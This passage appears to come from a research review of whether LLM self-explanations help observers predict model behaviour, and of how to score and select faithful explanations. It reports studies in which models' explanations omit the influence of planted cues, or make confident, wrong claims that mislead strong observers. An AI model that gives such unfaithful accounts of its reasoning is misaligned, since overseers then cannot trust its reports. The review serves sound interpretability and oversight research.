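| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

In every family, a model's own explanations helped observers more than other models' explanations did, and the 95% intervals for the advantage all exclude zero. But explanations by other models provided 88% to 95% of the benefit, so most of what helped the observers was not specific to the model they were trying to predict. This is consistent with Hong and Roth's finding that one model's chain of thought also helps to predict other models.

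Mayne and colleagues attribute the advantage to privileged self-knowledge. Some of the advantage may come from reasoning that a model writes before answering and other models don't see. The Gemma models write no such reasoning and still had an advantage of 1.7 points, which the researchers take as evidence of introspection. But this advantage could also come from habit. A model that gives a patient's age a lot of weight may also mention age in most of its explanations, without any access to how it made a particular decision.

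The result is encouraging for selection because it shows that a model's explanations contain some information about that model that other models' explanations lack, but it doesn't show how that information is spread among the samples. The GPT-5 models' advantage of 4.3 points could come from every explanation contributing 4.3 points, in which case selection would gain nothing from it. Or one explanation in five could contribute about 21 points and the rest nothing. Sixteen samples would then include at least one good explanation 97% of the time, and a scorer that recognised it could raise the advantage nearly fivefold. Repeating the swap with several explanations of each answer would show which is closer to the truth.

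### Results with other questions and observers

The gain varies widely between studies. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), the models answered yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA. Language models wrote some of the follow-up questions, and the others came from specific linguistic edits, such as changing "Do all birds fly?" to "Do some birds fly?". Post-hoc explanations raised a weaker judge model's accuracy by 31.5 points on average and a stronger one's by 15.6. Chains of thought did about as well (30.2 and 14.9 points).

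Explanations helped human observers far less. When 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers, explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, roughly 15 more correct predictions out of 700. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs and reasoned that the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an example of a persuasive explanation that distracts the reader.

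Part of the difference between people and judge models may come from the scoring. People had to guess every time, while the judges could decline to answer. Without explanations, the weaker judge scored 40.5% on one set of yes-or-no questions, below the 50% expected from random guessing, which suggests that declining counted as an error. If so, explanations could raise a judge's accuracy just by making it decline less often. The judge's predictions also matched people's only about 60% of the time, so it is a poor substitute for them.

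Hong and Roth (June 2026) tested explanations on reading-comprehension questions, with another question about the same passage as the follow-up. They compared the models' own explanations with a feature attribution method that finds the most influential parts of the passage. The table shows how many points each type of explanation added to the share of answers that the judge predicted exactly.

| What the judge received | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
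|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Post-hoc explanation | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Influential features reworded by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential words | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

Here chains of thought were far more useful than post-hoc explanations, although the two had been nearly equal on StrategyQA. This may be because a longer text about the passage is more likely to contain the answer to a follow-up question, whether or not it describes how the model reasons. For example, one follow-up question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the model had already stated in its chain of thought that the passage doesn't mention that office.

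The most influential sentence helped users predict the reading-comprehension model three to five times as much as the model's post-hoc explanation did. Developers may therefore help users more by showing them that sentence than by ranking post-hoc explanations. The more fluent, reworded version added only about two points.

These three studies all found that explanations help on average, but in *Would this change your answer?* (2026), explanations by two Qwen models didn't improve observers' predictions. The observers were five language models, ranging from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8, and they already had a transcript of what the model did. After the researchers trained the Qwen models to explain themselves, the explanations helped weak observers but hurt strong ones, because the explanations made confident, specific claims that were often wrong. The researchers suggest that the results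 may differ from Mayne and colleagues' because the tasks were different.

If the same explanations can help one observer and mislead another, a ranking is valid only for observers like the one that produced it. A developer who scores explanations with a small model could select ones that mislead an expert.

### Choosing explanations as examples for a prompt

*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (August 2026) selects explanations by faithfulness score, but does so to make a model more accurate. In-context learning means putting worked examples in the prompt so that the model can imitate them. Each prompt contained six questions that the model had previously got wrong, with the right answers and the model's explanations of those answers. The researchers chose the six either at random or because their explanations had the highest or lowest faithfulness scores. They used two faithfulness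 metrics, four models and six sets of questions. Accuracy averaged 70.6% with random examples, and the table gives the change from that in percentage points.

| Examples chosen | First metric | Second metric |
|---|---|---|
| Most faithful | +1.0 | +0.9 |
| Least faithful | −3.5 | −4.1 |

Faithful examples did better on average, but this depends heavily on a few results. Under the first metric, one large Llama model gained 35 points on the GSM8K maths problems. Without that result, the most faithful examples would have lowered accuracy by about half a point on average. Under the second metric, leaving out GSM8K reverses the order, with gains of 2.8 points for the least faithful examples and 1.1 for the most faithful.

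The study also ranked questions together with their explanations, rather than ranking several explanations of the same question. Choosing a more faithful explanation therefore meant choosing a different question, and some questions make better examples than others. On e-SNLI, a set of sentence pairs, the researchers combined human-written explanations with the questions they had picked by scoring the models' explanations. Accuracy was 1.5 to 3.7 points higher than with random questions, even when the picked questions had the lowest scores. Nobody had scored the human explanations, so their faithfulness can't be the cause. Accuracy varied by about as much from one random selection to another, so the difference could also be chance.

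As in Wiegreffe and colleagues' study of GPT-3, the models were explaining answers they hadn't chosen, so it is unclear what their explanations could be faithful to. The two metrics classified about half the explanations differently. Some of these differences arise because the first metric labels only the top quarter as faithful, however many pass the second.

### Simulatability as a scorer

To use simulatability in best-of-n selection, a developer would sample n explanations of one answer, prepare k changed questions and have the model answer each once. The observer would then predict those k answers with each explanation in turn, and the developer would select the explanation that led to the most correct predictions. The observer's predictions without an explanation are the same for every candidate, so they don't affect the ranking.

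Once the changed questions are written, the test requires n explanations, k answers and n·k predictions. With 16 explanations and 10 changed questions, that means 10 answers and 160 predictions, and each further explanation adds ten predictions. By comparison, ranking 16 explanations with LIME took 8,500 model evaluations. A prediction can also be a single word. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) had their observer models answer without reasoning first and found that reasoning didn't make them more accurate.

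The winner's curse inflates the winner's score on these ten questions. Suppose all 16 explanations are equally good, and each gives the observer an 80% chance of predicting any answer correctly. The chance that a particular explanation gets all ten right is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. The chance that at least one of the 16 does is

1 − (1 − 0.8¹⁰)¹⁶ = 84%

If the predictions are treated as independent, the winner will score 98% on average, but on new questions it will score 80%, like all the others. Selection will have raised the score by 18 points without improving how well the explanation predicts the model's behaviour. The developer therefore has to test the winner on questions that were not used in the ranking.

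The new questions should also be of a different kind from those used for selection. If every question used for selection changes the hotel's name, an explanation that mentions only the name will win even if the praise mattered too. Testing the winner on more name changes wouldn't reveal the omission.

Once the developer knows from the changed questions that deleting the hotel's name changes the verdict, the software can show the user that result directly. This is simpler and more reliable than selecting an explanation that mentions the name. Selecting an explanation adds information only if it also predicts the model's answers to questions that nobody has tested.

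The swap experiments suggest a further refinement, since an explanation full of sound general advice could score higher than one that gives the reason specific to that model. To favour the model-specific explanation, the developer could measure how much each explanation helps to predict other models' answers to the same questions and subtract that from its score. With one comparison model, this would roughly double the number of predictions.

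### Evidence from training

Hase and Potts came closest to testing such a scorer, as part of a training method. They sampled several chains of thought for a question, had an observer use each one to predict the model's answer to a changed version of the question, and counted a chain as faithful if the prediction was right. Typically, 75% of single chains were faithful by this measure, and for 85% of questions, a set of eight chains contained at least one that was.

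All eight chains failed for 15% of questions. If they had passed or failed independently, that would have happened only once in about 65,000 questions. For most questions where a single chain fails, sampling seven more doesn't help, so selection can lower the failure rate from 25% to 15% at best. Even that is optimistic, because each question had only one changed version, used both to select the chain and to test it, so some chains would have passed by luck. The chains also came before the answers, so this is joint selection of chain and answer. Hase and Potts give the figures as typical of their training data, not as the result of a controlled experiment.

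When no sampled chain passed, they had the model rewrite one, which worked about half the time. Rewriting was much more effective when the prompt contained a cue, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours a particular answer, where the rewritten chain could just admit the cue's influence. In one comparison, training on rewritten chains reached in two hours a level of performance that took reinforcement learning with eight samples per question more than ten hours. With cues that hadn't appeared in training, rewriting scored 81% and reinforcement learning 67% on a measure that combines detecting a cue's influence with avoiding false alarms. Reinforcement learning probably did worse because sampling can only find admissions the model already makes.

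The benefits of training carried over to new questions. Before training, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b revealed a cue's influence to the observer in 12% of the sentence-pair cases where the cue had changed its answer. After training, it did so in 87%, with false alarms below 3%. The improvement was much smaller for changed questions without cues. On sentence pairs, reading the chain raised the observer's accuracy by 1.5 points before training and 2.4 points afterwards. Training on one type of changed question didn't help with the other.

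*Self-CTRL* (2026) also proposes training models with a score for how well an observer can predict their behaviour from their explanations. None of these studies selected among several explanations of one fixed answer and then tested the chosen one on new questions.

In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) used a similar reward for reinforcement learning. They inserted a word or a biased hint into a question and recorded whether the model's answer changed. With the answer to the altered question held fixed, the model then wrote 16 explanations of it. An explanation received a reward of 1 if it mentioned an insertion that had changed the answer or left out one that hadn't, and 0 otherwise.

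Faithfulness is measured, as in Siegel and colleagues' earlier test, by the correlation between how much an input affects the model's answer and whether the explanation mentions it. For inserted words, training raised this correlation on test questions from near zero to 0.54 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.40 for Qwen3-8B. For biased hints, the paper reports 0.66 and 0.61. It reports the same two figures for a separate experiment in which the models only had to say whether a hint had changed their answer, so one pair may be a mistake.

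The main results include no comparison with best-of-16, although the experiment already generates and scores 16 explanations per question. Best-of-16 would avoid a weakness that Cheah and colleagues acknowledge. They recorded which insertions changed the model's answers before training, but training can change the answers as well as the explanations, so some of the improvement may come from answers that shifted to match the old records. Best-of-n does not change the model, so the records would remain accurate.
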